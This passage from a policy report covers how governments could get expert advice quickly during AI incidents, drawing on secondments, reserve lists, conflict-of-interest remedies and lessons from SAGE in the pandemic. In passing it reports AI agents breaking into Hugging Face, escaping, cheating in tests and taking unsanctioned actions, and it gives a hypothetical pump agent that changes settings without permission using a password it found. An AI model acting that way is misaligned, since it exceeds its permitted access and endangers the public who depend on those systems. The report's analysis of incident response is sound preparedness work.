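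A government could shorten the 48 hours considerably by keeping living reviews of a dozen likely questions, such as whether filters can be bypassed or whether people notice an agent's mistakes. The team would then only have to search for the last month's papers. Allied governments could divide up the list and publish it, which would avoid the duplication of 2020.

### When there is nothing to review

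A review can't explain an event that nobody has studied. When Hugging Face announced in July that an unknown agent had broken into its systems, researchers had already published papers on how agents cheat in tests, but nobody could have learned from them which agent was responsible or whether it was still active. That information was in OpenAI's logs and in the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR later read. The UN panel could write its brief only after METR and the companies had published their findings. Similarly, no literature search in December would have found the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI were keeping secret.

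The wording of a question usually shows whether a review can answer it. A review may answer a question about a class of systems ("Do filters like this hold?"), but officials need logs, tests and the engineers involved to answer one about a single event ("Why did this agent look for a password?"). A team that finds nothing relevant in its first two hours should tell the official and move its people to investigating the incident directly. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely* similarly says of toxic chemicals that when people face an immediate threat, a systematic review may have to come after protective action, "if at all".

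## Secondments and reserve lists of experts

When officials can't answer a question from published research, somebody has to read the logs and run the tests, and few people know how. Egan and colleagues point out that most technical expertise in advanced AI is in a handful of companies. A government that needs an answer quickly may have to borrow an expert from one of these companies, a university, or an evaluator such as METR.

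A secondment is a temporary posting of an expert to government. It differs from other ways of getting an expert's help mainly in who employs the person and how much of their time officials get.

| Arrangement | Who employs the expert | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The government | Full-time work, often for years |
| Secondment | Usually the home employer | Full-time work inside government for some months or a year or two |
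| Consultancy | The expert's own firm or a contractor | A defined piece of work for a fee |
| Advisory group | The home employer | Advice at meetings, often unpaid |
| Reserve list | The home employer | A promise to come when called, from someone officials have already cleared |

A reserve list only determines who can start quickly. Once an incident begins, a person on the list may join as a secondee, a consultant or a member of an advisory group.

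Unlike a report, a seconded expert can help an official work out what to ask and whom to ask. Suppose the pump agent's developer tells the government on Tuesday that it has "rolled out a fix", and an official asks whether the water supply is now safe. A seconded engineer knows that business customers can often stay on an older version of a model so that an update doesn't break their software, so she asks instead how many water companies are still running the old version. She also knows that the developer's press office won't have that number but the team that manages customer accounts will, and she may have worked with someone on that team.

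### Borrowed scientists in the pandemic

Almost every British government department has a chief scientific adviser, usually a senior academic on secondment, according to Whitty and Collet-Fenson. Angela McLean, an Oxford mathematical biologist, was already the Ministry of Defence's adviser when Covid-19 reached Britain, and she went on to co-chair the government's main group of epidemic modellers. Departments also kept lists of experts to call in an emergency. The earlier members of SAGE tended to come from these lists, and officials later added others to fill gaps in skills. Less than 12 weeks passed between the first international reports of the disease and the first British wave, so there was little time to recruit new experts.

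Volunteers were plentiful but harder to use quickly. In March 2020 the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, asked modellers from other fields to help and received about 1,800 offers. Most of the volunteers had never modelled an epidemic, and the specialists who could have taught them had no time. Some still did useful work on new papers and on how the virus spread indoors.

In the United States, several hundred volunteers with the COVID Tracking Project had the skills but no access to federal data. Every day for a year they collected figures on tests, hospital patients and deaths from state websites, often by hand, because the federal government was slow to publish complete national figures. Officials in both the Trump and Biden administrations used the results. With access to the federal data, the volunteers could have spent more of that year on analysis.

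Both countries also ran vaccine programmes that relied on borrowed staff. About 60 of the roughly 90 leaders of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme, came from the Defense Department, and many had no background in health care. They knew contracts and logistics, while the health department supplied most of the scientists. The programme began in May 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccine in December. Britain's Vaccine Taskforce combined civil servants and people from industry under Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who took the job unpaid. It secured more than 350 million doses of seven possible vaccines. Large budgets and vaccines that happened to work probably mattered more than the borrowed staff, but ministers would have struggled to choose among the vaccines without people who had developed drugs.

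Whitty and Collet-Fenson say that most of the scientists' work for the British committees was unpaid and done well outside normal hours. Contracts also lagged behind the work. The modellers at seven universities who formed a consortium called JUNIPER had advised the government for most of a year before receiving a dedicated grant around the end of 2020. People can work like this for a fortnight but not for two years. A single AI incident may last only days, but 2026 had one after another from June to December, and the same few experts could expect a call each time.

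Governments also lost knowledge when seconded experts left. Bingham left at the end of 2020 and her successor, Clive Dix, a few months later. Both later complained that the government had let the taskforce's expertise disperse. One remedy is to give departing experts a part-time role. Jade Leung, who helped to build AISI, gave up her full-time jobs as its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would remain as vice-chair and advise the AI taskforce on security.

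### Staff and pay at AISI and CAISSI

A government that employs enough experts needs to borrow fewer. AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and they came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, and AISI published its own test results six days later. It could do so because its testers were already on staff and had access to the model.

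CAISI is much smaller than AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, which suggests CAISI has about 30 people. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer counts $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan. Both comparisons put AISI's budget at roughly $80–90 million a year, and in October the British government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

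The AI Security Institute (AISI) still can't match what companies pay. Its September 2026 job advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*, offers £65,000 to £145,000. At the top of that range, the base salary is £74,605 and the rest, almost half the total, is a "technical allowance". The New York Times reports that many AISI staff turned down company packages worth millions of dollars.

Slow recruitment is easier to fix than low pay. AI researchers are used to starting a job about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The British civil service normally has to hire through open competition, which takes much longer. In 2024 AISI asked the commission, which regulates this hiring, for help. They agreed on "class approvals", which let AISI fill a small number of specialist posts without open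 competition, as long as it holds technical and behavioural interviews and reports on whom it appoints. The commission later expanded the scheme and extended it to other organisations. The approvals make hiring faster, but the September advertisement still lists up to six selection stages, so AISI is unlikely to recruit anyone during an incident.

On 30 September, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed all six of CAISSI's teams as "not hiring at this time". CAISSI also requires employees to be US citizens, which excludes many of the people who build American AI models. By contrast, AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work.

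A young agency can also lose its staff quickly. In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss its probationary employees, meaning recent hires. CAISI's predecessor was little more than a year old, so the cut would have hit it especially hard.

### Routes into government and security clearance

AISI's advertisement mentions secondment as one way to join. In the United States the route depends on where the expert works.

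| US route | Who can use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Guest researcher at NIST | Outside researchers, by agreement with their employer | Terms vary |
| NRC Research Associateship | Researchers who apply for a fellowship | Two application rounds a year, in February and August |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, other non-profits and state or local governments | Two years, renewable for another two |
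| Special government employee | Anyone, including company staff who keep their jobs | 130 days in a year |

NIST has long hosted people who work for other organizations. In January 2025 it had about 3,500 guest researchers, students and postdocs alongside 3,400 employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* listed guest researchers and collaborations with non-profits among the ways to get involved. Paperwork limits how quickly these routes can bring in experts during an incident. An engineer at an AI company can't use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and a researcher who wanted an associateship in September would have had to wait until February to apply.

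In June 2025 the US Army created a small reserve of company experts by commissioning four technology executives, including OpenAI's chief product officer and Meta's chief technology officer, as part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it on technology. They keep their civilian jobs. Neither AISI nor CAISI has announced a similar reserve for AI incidents.

Security clearance can take longer than the incident. Everyone who joins AISI needs a criminal record check and a basic identity and background check. Some posts also require a Counter Terrorist Check, Security Check clearance for work with secret material, or Developed Vetting for regular access to top secret material. Britain's vetting agency has aimed to finish most Counter Terrorist Checks and Security Checks within 25 working days and most Developed Vetting within 95, though it has often missed the Developed Vetting target. In the United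 States, a top secret clearance took about eight months on average in late 2024. Agencies can sometimes grant interim access sooner.

Residence rules may rule out a candidate before vetting starts. The AI Security Institute tells applicants that the first two levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and Developed Vetting at least ten. An engineer who moved from San Francisco to London in June 2026 would usually have to wait until mid-2028 to qualify for a Security Check.

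Most work on an AI incident doesn't need a security clearance, because company logs are confidential but not classified. But clearance matters a great deal in a case like the December cryptography findings, which Britain received through classified channels. Many of the best cryptographers work at universities, and a government that had cleared some of them in advance could have asked for their opinion the same day.

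### The conflict of interest

The people who understand a model best work for its developer or a rival, or own shares in one of them. Government testers can't fully replace them. According to The New York Times, AISI's researchers are not told how developers train their leading models, so if an incident began with a mistake in training, only the developer's staff may be able to explain it.

An engineer from the developer has a reason to play the incident down, since a recall would hurt colleagues and reduce the value of the engineer's shares. Someone from a rival has a reason to exaggerate it, and could also take what they learn about the developer's methods back to their employer. An official who excludes both will get less biased advice, but from people who know less.

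As with published studies, advice that goes against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight. An engineer from a rival company who says the danger is small is one example. This reasoning fails when the whole industry stands to gain from the same answer. If experts from three competing companies agree that no new restrictions are necessary, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

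Former employees are a harder case, and in 2026 the two governments seem to have treated them very differently. According to the AI Security Institute, its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and Leung once led OpenAI's governance team. In April, the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISSI, then dropped him. Transformer says the White House removed him four days into the job, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that it did so after realising he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) instead says the department selected someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. In a letter, Khanna (2026), a Democratic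 congressman, says many people blame the administration's hostility to Anthropic for the reversal.

If a past job at a developer disqualified people, AISI would lose much of its leadership and CAISI would lose its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano. He ran a team at OpenAI and, according to the US Department of Commerce, launched the evaluation project that is now part of METR. The field is so small that OpenAI, the evaluator that investigated its agents, and the government office that tests its models are all linked to him. An official shouldn't treat their three opinions as fully independent, though these links don't make any of their findings wrong.

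Concern about these links is reasonable, because a former employee may still own shares, have friends at the company or hope to return. People also move from government to AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, took a role at Anthropic while intending to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest". Experts from non-profits can attract the same criticism. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that a White House adviser brought in staff with ties to a non-profit that had received money from a major investor in Anthropic.

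### What each remedy costs in speed

Governments have several ways to use experts who have a conflict of interest. The delays below are rough estimates for officials who have made no preparations.

| Remedy | What the expert does | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Lists employers, shares and other interests | Under an hour |
| Recusal | Stays out of decisions that affect those interests | Minutes, or days if officials need a substitute |
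| Divestment | Sells the shares | Days for listed shares, weeks or months for private ones |
| Mixed team | Works with people from several employers | A day or more, to agree on confidentiality |
| Pairing | Explains the system while an outside evaluator checks the answers | Up to two weeks to agree on terms, then some hours for each check |

Disclosing a conflict of interest is the quickest remedy and probably the weakest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers who were paid more when the volunteer guessed accurately suggested about $16 on average. Those paid more when the volunteer guessed high suggested about $20, or about $24 if they had to disclose this incentive. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not by enough, so their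 guesses were worse with disclosure than without it. The experiment was much simpler than a national emergency, but it is a good reason to have someone check a conflicted expert's claims even after full disclosure.

Recusal works better when it covers particular decisions instead of the whole incident. Patrick Vallance, who came to government from the drug company GSK, still held about £600,000 of its shares while he was chief scientific adviser during the pandemic. The government said he had no part in commercial decisions on buying vaccines, but he went on giving scientific advice. Similarly, the developer's engineer could explain the pump agent's logs on Tuesday morning and leave the room before officials discuss whether to order a recall. Full recusal is much more disruptive for a small office. If CAISSI has about 30 people in six teams of about five, sending home two former OpenAI employees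 could remove almost half of the people who know how to run a particular test.

Selling shares removes the financial interest but takes too long to arrange during an incident. It can also cost the expert a lot of money. Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined, a decision he has called "expensive". The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 its value looked likely to reach $900 billion. A government can ask a permanent chair to sell, but few engineers would give up that much for a three-week posting.

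The American vaccine programme compromised on conflicts of interest. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at GSK, led its scientific work as a contractor paid $1, which exempted him from some of the ethics rules for federal employees. He sold stock options in Moderna worth about $12 million but kept roughly $10 million of GSK shares, even though GSK was helping to develop a vaccine that the programme later funded. The government got its expert within days, but the arrangement led to a public argument about his motives. Such an argument could do more harm in an AI incident, where officials may have to persuade the public that a system is safe to switch back on.

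Mixed teams let people with different interests challenge one another, but competitors can't freely share technical secrets, and their lawyers may worry about antitrust law. Pairing avoids much of this because it involves only one company. METR's work on the Hugging Face breach was close to pairing, but almost two weeks passed before METR and OpenAI agreed on the questions. With a standard agreement already in place, they might have started within a day or two.

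Pairing also depends on company staff who feel free to speak, and fewer may volunteer after OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact. A secondment agreement could bar the home employer from punishing the expert for answers given in good faith. It should also say who pays the salary, since an engineer who depends on the developer for pay isn't really working for the government.

Governments can instead train people who never join a developer but know it well. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed placing auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors who work full-time at American nuclear power stations. It also proposed regular interviews with company staff and a permanent AI emergency unit. An auditor already working at the developer could start on an incident within an hour. Over time, though, auditors may become too friendly with the company.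 The US nuclear regulator reduces this risk by normally limiting inspectors to seven years at one plant, but with rotation each replacement has to learn the systems from scratch.

### How long a reserve list should be

Officials can shorten almost all the delays in the table by doing the work beforehand. The European Union already does this for cyberattacks through its Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of security firms contracted in advance to help with major incidents. For AI, each person on a reserve list could have a current clearance, a signed secondment agreement with an agreed daily rate, and a declaration of interests updated every few months. Officials would then know at the start of an incident which experts can see everything, which can only explain logs, and which should not be involved.

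The list has to include far more experts than officials will need in any one incident, because many will have a conflict of interest or be unavailable. Suppose that 40% of the experts have a conflict in a typical incident and that half of the rest can't come at short notice. Each expert then has a 30% chance of being usable. If officials need three people, a list of ten will be enough only about 62% of the time, but a list of 20 will be enough about 96% of the time.

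This calculation is too optimistic because it treats each expert's conflict of interest as independent. If 12 of the 20 work for OpenAI or own its shares, an incident at OpenAI rules out all 12 at once. A government should therefore limit how many people on the list have ties to any one developer, and include university researchers and independent evaluators with no ties to developers. It should also run drills to check whether the phone numbers still work and how many of the 20 turn up. Egan and colleagues recommend regular exercises that bring together government, companies and non-profits.

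## Advisory groups and how they brief decision-makers

A reserve list can bring twenty experts into government within days, but they can't all brief the minister. Somebody has to choose the questions, gather the answers and reduce them to a page that a busy person without technical training can act on. In a British emergency, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) does this. The fullest account of how it worked during the pandemic is *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decision-making.

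### From a question to a briefing

SAGE has no standing members. The government's chief scientific adviser invites experts suited to each emergency, and the group normally works alongside COBR, the committee that directs the government's response from the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The adviser can also call a "precautionary SAGE" before COBR has met, as in 2024 over bird flu in the United States. Patrick Vallance called the first such meeting on the coronavirus on 22 January 2020.

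The Institute for Government's *Scientific Advisory Group on Emergencies (SAGE)* counts at least ten earlier emergencies in which the group advised. Most were short. During the pandemic it met 105 times in just over two years, and more than 350 scientists contributed. A typical question went through five stages:

1. Officials sent SAGE a question, at first through COBR's secretariat and from May 2020 through a Covid-19 taskforce in the Cabinet Office.
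2. A subgroup worked on it. One called SPI-M-O modelled the epidemic, another called SPI-B studied behaviour, and others covered subjects such as social care.
3. SAGE discussed the results. Invited experts debated them, while officials from government departments observed and could ask questions.
4. Civil servants wrote minutes in the form of a single consensus statement, which Vallance and his co-chair, Christopher Whitty, approved.
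5. Vallance and Whitty briefed the prime minister and other ministers in person.

Whitty described the consensus statement as a central view of the science, with the spread of opinion around it where necessary. It was not supposed to be a compromise. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modellers, estimated that reaching consensus added two days at most, and Hallett thought the delay worthwhile. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, said ministers needed a single view because a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask which one to believe, and would end up relying on one person.

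Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the modelling group, objected that the minutes left out minority views and so narrowed the choices that ministers saw. Vallance and Whitty tried to convey the range of opinion aloud, but this helped only the people in the room. Some minutes included ratings of how confident the experts were in a finding, but most did not. Whitty told the Inquiry that SAGE should have included these ratings from the beginning.

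The scientists also lost time on questions that were vague or required more detail than the data could support. Departments sent requests directly to subgroups, with deadlines that one chair called "almost impossible". The scientists rarely learned what happened to their answers. James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural group, said its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole".

### Advice that ministers were glad to hear

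Ministers have little reason to question advice they like. This concerns Freedman (2020), in *Scientific Advice at a Time of Emergency. SAGE and Covid‐19*, more than the usual worry that they will ignore advice they dislike. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, served on the official inquiry into Britain's part in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 2002 the government asked its intelligence committee how Iraq might use chemical and biological weapons in a war, and then how to present the evidence to the public. Both times, the government assumed that Iraq had the weapons. The committee's assessment was wrong, but ministers never challenged it because it supported what they already planned to do.

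Freedman sees a similar failure in early 2020. In late February the modellers wrote that whether to start with strict measures or add them gradually was a "political decision". SAGE nevertheless favoured adding them gradually, largely because its members doubted that people would obey strict rules for long. Ministers welcomed the extra time this gave them. Meanwhile the scientists were guessing what ministers would accept. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told the Inquiry that his group had spent too little time on lockdowns in early March because it wasn't clear that they were politically acceptable. Britain locked down a week later than Hallett thinks it should have.

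SAGE also assumed that the government was protecting care homes. It seems no one asked the group about the danger of moving elderly patients from hospitals into care homes. A minister might have uncovered this assumption by asking, "What are you assuming we are doing?"

Freedman concludes that ministers should question advisers early and often instead of waiting for an agreed statement. Close contact can also make people suspect that the government is steering its advisers, as many did in April 2020 when newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had attended SAGE. The minutes later showed that he had played a minor part in four meetings. Freedman thinks publishing the advice gives some protection, because outsiders can then see when a government has disregarded it.

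In an AI incident, the advice a minister most wants to hear will often be that the developer's fix works and the product can go back on sale. The minister should ask which test would show it if the fix had failed, and whether anyone has run that test.

Questioning experts takes some understanding of the subject. Vallance wrote in his diary in May 2020 that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, was "clearly bamboozled". Ministers often mistook scenarios, which explore what would happen under certain assumptions, for forecasts. In autumn 2020 the government used worst-case scenarios to justify a second lockdown, and the press then attacked the modellers because their "predictions" had not come true. Hallett suggests preparing a short course on the main scientific concepts for ministers to take at the start of an emergency.

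### Too few kinds of expert

Vallance and Whitty drew up the first list of participants in consultation with SAGE's secretariat, and included people who had worked on earlier epidemics such as Ebola. Vallance admitted that he tended to choose experts who were already "known". Leon Danon, a member of the modelling group, thought that researchers from two London institutions dominated it and that this had made the advice less robust. At first, the modellers and the behavioural scientists had no links with each other. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The UK response to covid-19* (2021) also found a particular early reliance on modellers and an apparent gap in independent advice on non-medical effects.

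Whitty warned that if SAGE had included every group with an interest, it would have become "impossibly large", with less opportunity for anyone to challenge the science. Having a separate group for each kind of expertise avoids this, but the government never set one up for economics. It relied on the Treasury, which could not estimate the cost of a lockdown or the cost of not having one. In October 2020 Johnson was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis".

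A SAGE for AI could go wrong in the same way by inviting only machine-learning researchers. They might explain why an agent breaks its limits, but they couldn't tell a minister how many hospitals would lose their appointment systems if the government switched the agent off. In the pump case, the water engineers know whether a wrong setting empties a reservoir or only lowers the pressure in a few streets.

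### Secrecy and Independent SAGE

At first the public did not know who sat on SAGE or what they had advised. Earlier governments had published minutes only after an emergency ended, and officials wanted ministers to be able to consider options in private. In the spring of 2020 David King, a former chief scientific adviser, responded to this secrecy by setting up Independent SAGE, a group of about a dozen scientists with no official role. It published reports and recommended policies, and from June it gave weekly briefings that up to 20,000 people watched online.

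The government released the first SAGE papers on 20 March, the names of participants who agreed to be named on 4 May, and the minutes on 29 May. According to Hallett, it then routinely published new material within two weeks, though the Institute for Government notes that the government sometimes missed its target of a month. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) argued that openness is the best protection against groupthink because it invites other scientists to "tell me why I am wrong".

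Independent SAGE could do this partly because the government published weekly infection figures. An outside group would have far less to examine after an incident with a closed AI model. It would need the test results as well as the minutes, and preferably some access to the model.

Publishing their names put some advisers at risk. Two men assaulted Whitty in a London park, and he needed police protection for nine months. Other people threatened to cut the throats of Van-Tam's family. Whitty favours publishing advice by default but thinks it may sometimes be right to withhold names. The same approach seems sensible for AI, provided that an independent official can see the advisers' names and interests.

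### "Following the science"

Ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett criticises the phrase for suggesting that scientific advice alone determined policy, when ministers were also weighing the economy and much else. She says it also made the science sound settled, so people were confused when the advice changed.

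Alex Thomas, an expert witness, told the Inquiry that ministers had used the phrase as a "shield" when decisions were unpopular. Robin Swann, then Northern Ireland's health minister, disagreed and said that politicians had considered the advice and then decided. He may be right about the meetings he attended, but the public couldn't tell that from the phrase. Vallance later called it a poor choice of words because it conflated the advice with the policy.

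The Institute for Government's *Science advice in a crisis* found that the government did not consult its scientific advisers on Eat Out to Help Out, a scheme that subsidised restaurant meals in August 2020. The government did consult SAGE about the return of university students, but too late for the advice to be useful.

A minister who turns an AI system back on after an incident could say: "Our testers found no fault in 300 runs. That doesn't rule one out, but hospitals need this system, and I have decided to turn it back on." This would be more honest than saying "the experts have confirmed the system is safe", and people would know whom to blame if the system failed.

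### What the Inquiry recommended

Hallett judged that SAGE had given high-quality advice under great pressure and did not need fundamental change. She found that the four governments it advised had done "too little, too late", according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025). The UK Government (2026) replied in March. The table covers the recommendations that most affect emergency advice.

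| Recommendation | Government's reply |
|---|---|
| Invite Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to SAGE from the outset | Done; their chief scientific advisers will at least observe |
| Keep a register of experts and refresh it through open calls | A register exists; officials will improve selection in 2026 and "explore options" for open calls |
| Routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice, with minutes | SAGE papers will appear as soon as practicable; no firm promise on economic advice |
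| Give advisers standard terms, including pay where they miss other work | Officials will update the terms by 2027 and write guidance on compensating employers |
| Run a long emergency through a central taskforce that commissions and combines advice | Officials have drafted plans for a pandemic taskforce |

Hallett also suggested changes outside the formal recommendations. Minutes should state how confident the group is and what causes any uncertainty. Advisers should offer ministers a range of options, and officials should later tell the advisers how the government used their work. These steps would all be quick and useful in an AI incident.

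The reply on publication allows the government to withhold advice where "novel aspects of the emergency" mean that sharing it could cause harm. This exception could matter a great deal for AI, because almost any AI incident will have novel aspects. Officials could reasonably use it to keep a working jailbreak secret, but they could also stretch it to cover an embarrassing test result.

### Whether advisers should recommend a policy

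Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, calls advice "normatively heavy" if it recommends a specific policy and "normatively light" if it does not. Offering a menu of options is light advice, and so is telling the minister that the pump agent will probably misbehave again this week. The advice becomes heavy if the adviser adds, "You should cut off its access to the pumps."

Birch thinks advisers should normally avoid heavy advice, because voters can hold politicians, but not scientists, to account for decisions. He argues that a grave emergency can override this rule. SAGE gave something close to heavy advice on 16 March 2020, when it said the evidence supported introducing more social distancing as soon as possible.

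There is a practical reason for the exception. A minister who receives four options at midnight and must choose by 6 a.m. will probably ask what the adviser would do. The adviser then either refuses to help or gives a private recommendation that nobody else can check. If the recommendation is in writing, other experts can challenge it, and the public can later see whether the minister followed it.

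One objection to advisers making recommendations is that experts know only part of what matters. An AI researcher may recommend switching off a system without knowing that ambulances depend on it. The adviser can partly address this by making the recommendation conditional: "Switch it off, unless the ambulance service says it can't cope." The "following the science" episode also suggests that a nervous minister could hide behind a written recommendation. But ministers hid behind SAGE even though it mostly avoided recommendations, so withholding them doesn't solve this problem.

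It is harder to say who should decide that an emergency is grave enough to justify a recommendation. Advisers who can declare an emergency give themselves more influence, and the pandemic emergency lasted two years. In a year with as many AI incidents as 2026, recommendations could easily become normal practice. A narrower rule would allow one only if the minister asks for it, or if the decision window will close before advisers can set out the options properly. The recommendation should also expire after a few days unless the advisers renew it.

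Not everyone accepts that advisers should hold back in normal times. Michie (2024), in *Reflections on UK science–policy relationships in the light of Covid-19*, asks whether scientists have a social responsibility to discuss what their evidence means for policy and to challenge politicians who contradict it. SAGE's preference for gradual measures also shows that advisers can favour a policy without openly recommending it. SAGE's advisers had in effect made a political judgement about what the public would tolerate, and an open recommendation would at least have made that judgement easier to spot.

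Birch thinks SAGE's major mistake was relying too heavily on one set of "reasonable worst-case" assumptions. At the end of February 2020, these were that 80% of the population would catch the virus and 1% of those people would die, or about 500,000 deaths. A reasonable worst case describes what could happen if nobody did anything to prevent it, so it is little help in judging which measures would work. Birch wants worst cases to play a more limited role in planning. For an AI incident, advisers could describe the worst case alongside the most likely one, and estimate how much each available measure would change both.

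### Who would advise British ministers about AI

If an AI agent caused an emergency in Britain, ministers would probably turn first to AISI, which employs the government's testers, and to the National Cyber Security Centre if the agent had hacked someone. The chief scientific adviser could convene SAGE, and the AI taskforce, which Vallance now chairs, could also give advice. Ministers could receive four sets of advice on the first day, and they may have to combine them themselves unless somebody has already decided who will do it.

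It is not clear from public documents whether SAGE has a plan for an AI emergency. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), a written answer to Parliament from a Cabinet Office minister, describes AI as a "chronic risk" in the National Risk Register. Chronic risks are medium- to long-term challenges. The register's acute risks, such as a pandemic or a power cut, each come with a worst-case scenario that departments plan for. The science department keeps a separate AI risk register, which does include loss of control.

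The government also says it has drafted an operational plan for each "catastrophic" risk, setting out who meets and how they decide. If AI counts only as a chronic risk, there may be no such plan for it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) answered a question about how departments coordinate their preparations for loss of control by pointing to AISI's research. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, McLean's office has worked with AISI on scenarios for the years to 2030. But those scenarios are for testing policy, and officials would need something different during an emergency.

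SAGE could still meet quickly without a plan, because the chief scientific adviser can invite anyone. The bigger difficulty is AISI's possible conflict of interest. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that AISI changed its testing rules after the unsanctioned actions in its own tests that summer. If a similar test caused an emergency, AISI would be both the best-informed adviser and a party to the incident. SAGE would need AISI's evidence, but somebody from outside AISI should lead the discussion of what went wrong.

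Advisers also can't analyse logs that the developer refuses to hand over. According to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants the government to have emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, and wants regular exercises that include those companies. Exercises would also show whether SAGE's rules suit AI. The UK Government (2024) does not plan a full review of those rules until the relevant Inquiry modules end, and the Inquiry's final report may not appear until summer 2027.

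### The White House and CAISSI

Unlike SAGE, which only advises, the White House's Super Intelligence Force leads federal AI policy in the United States. It is the task force that demanded immediate incident reports in October. President Trump has also commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which may help with longer-term policy. But when a minister or president asks a question at midnight, answering it takes people who can test a model by morning. Most of the US government's specialists in this work are at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre.

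CAISSI has no permanent leader. The director who took over after the Burns affair in April resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, adds that the centre has stopped publishing its research. In August, Congress began asking why the centre no longer released reports on how safely AI systems performed.

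In the same report, two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, which it badly needs.

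The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It replied that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people".

No public evidence shows that the White House has changed a finding. The new reporting arrangement may not be why CAISSI stopped publishing, since publication had already stopped by August and the former officials described the arrangement as recent. But the two together are worse than either alone, because outsiders can no longer compare CAISSI's results with what officials say in public. Outsiders still don't know whether CAISSI examined the Fable 5 jailbreak before the Commerce Department restricted the model in June.

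### How much time a short reporting line saves

A CAISSI official who works down the corridor from the president's advisers can tell them about a test result within minutes, while SAGE's written statement could take two days longer. Advice took only two of the 17 days in the pump timetable at the start, but in a faster incident two days might be most of the time available to decide.

In Britain, Vallance and Whitty could brief Johnson in person while civil servants were still preparing the minutes, which saved much of that time and kept the written statement. An American tester could do the same and then file a dated written version that the White House can't edit. CAISI could send a copy to the Commerce Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, and publish it within two weeks, with any dangerous details removed.

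Freedman's criticism of SAGE supports having testers and politicians meet in person, since the politicians may ask about something the testers have overlooked, but it doesn't justify letting the politicians' staff decide which results to release or who keeps a job. An engineer who remembers that the White House removed CAISSI's director after four days may hesitate to report that a favoured company's model has failed. SAGE's academics had less to fear because universities paid their salaries. CAISSI could get some of that protection by giving its director a fixed term and asking two outside specialists to sign each urgent finding.

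### A model briefing note

The following note concerns the pump agent in the earlier case, 24 hours after a university laboratory reported the problem.

> As of 8 a.m. on Tuesday, we know with high confidence that version 4.2 of the pump agent changes pump settings without permission. It did so in 54 of our 200 simulated runs, while two rival products almost never did. The agent probably needs a password left in a shared folder to do this (moderate confidence). Without that folder, it behaved properly in all 200 runs. We don't know whether this has happened at any of the 31 water companies using the agent. The laboratory thinks the agent could cut off a district's water, but the developer says the pumps' physical limits would prevent this. Neither has checked at a real waterworks. Water engineers will report on the limits by noon on Wednesday, and the developer will finish searching its logs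 by 8 a.m. on Thursday.

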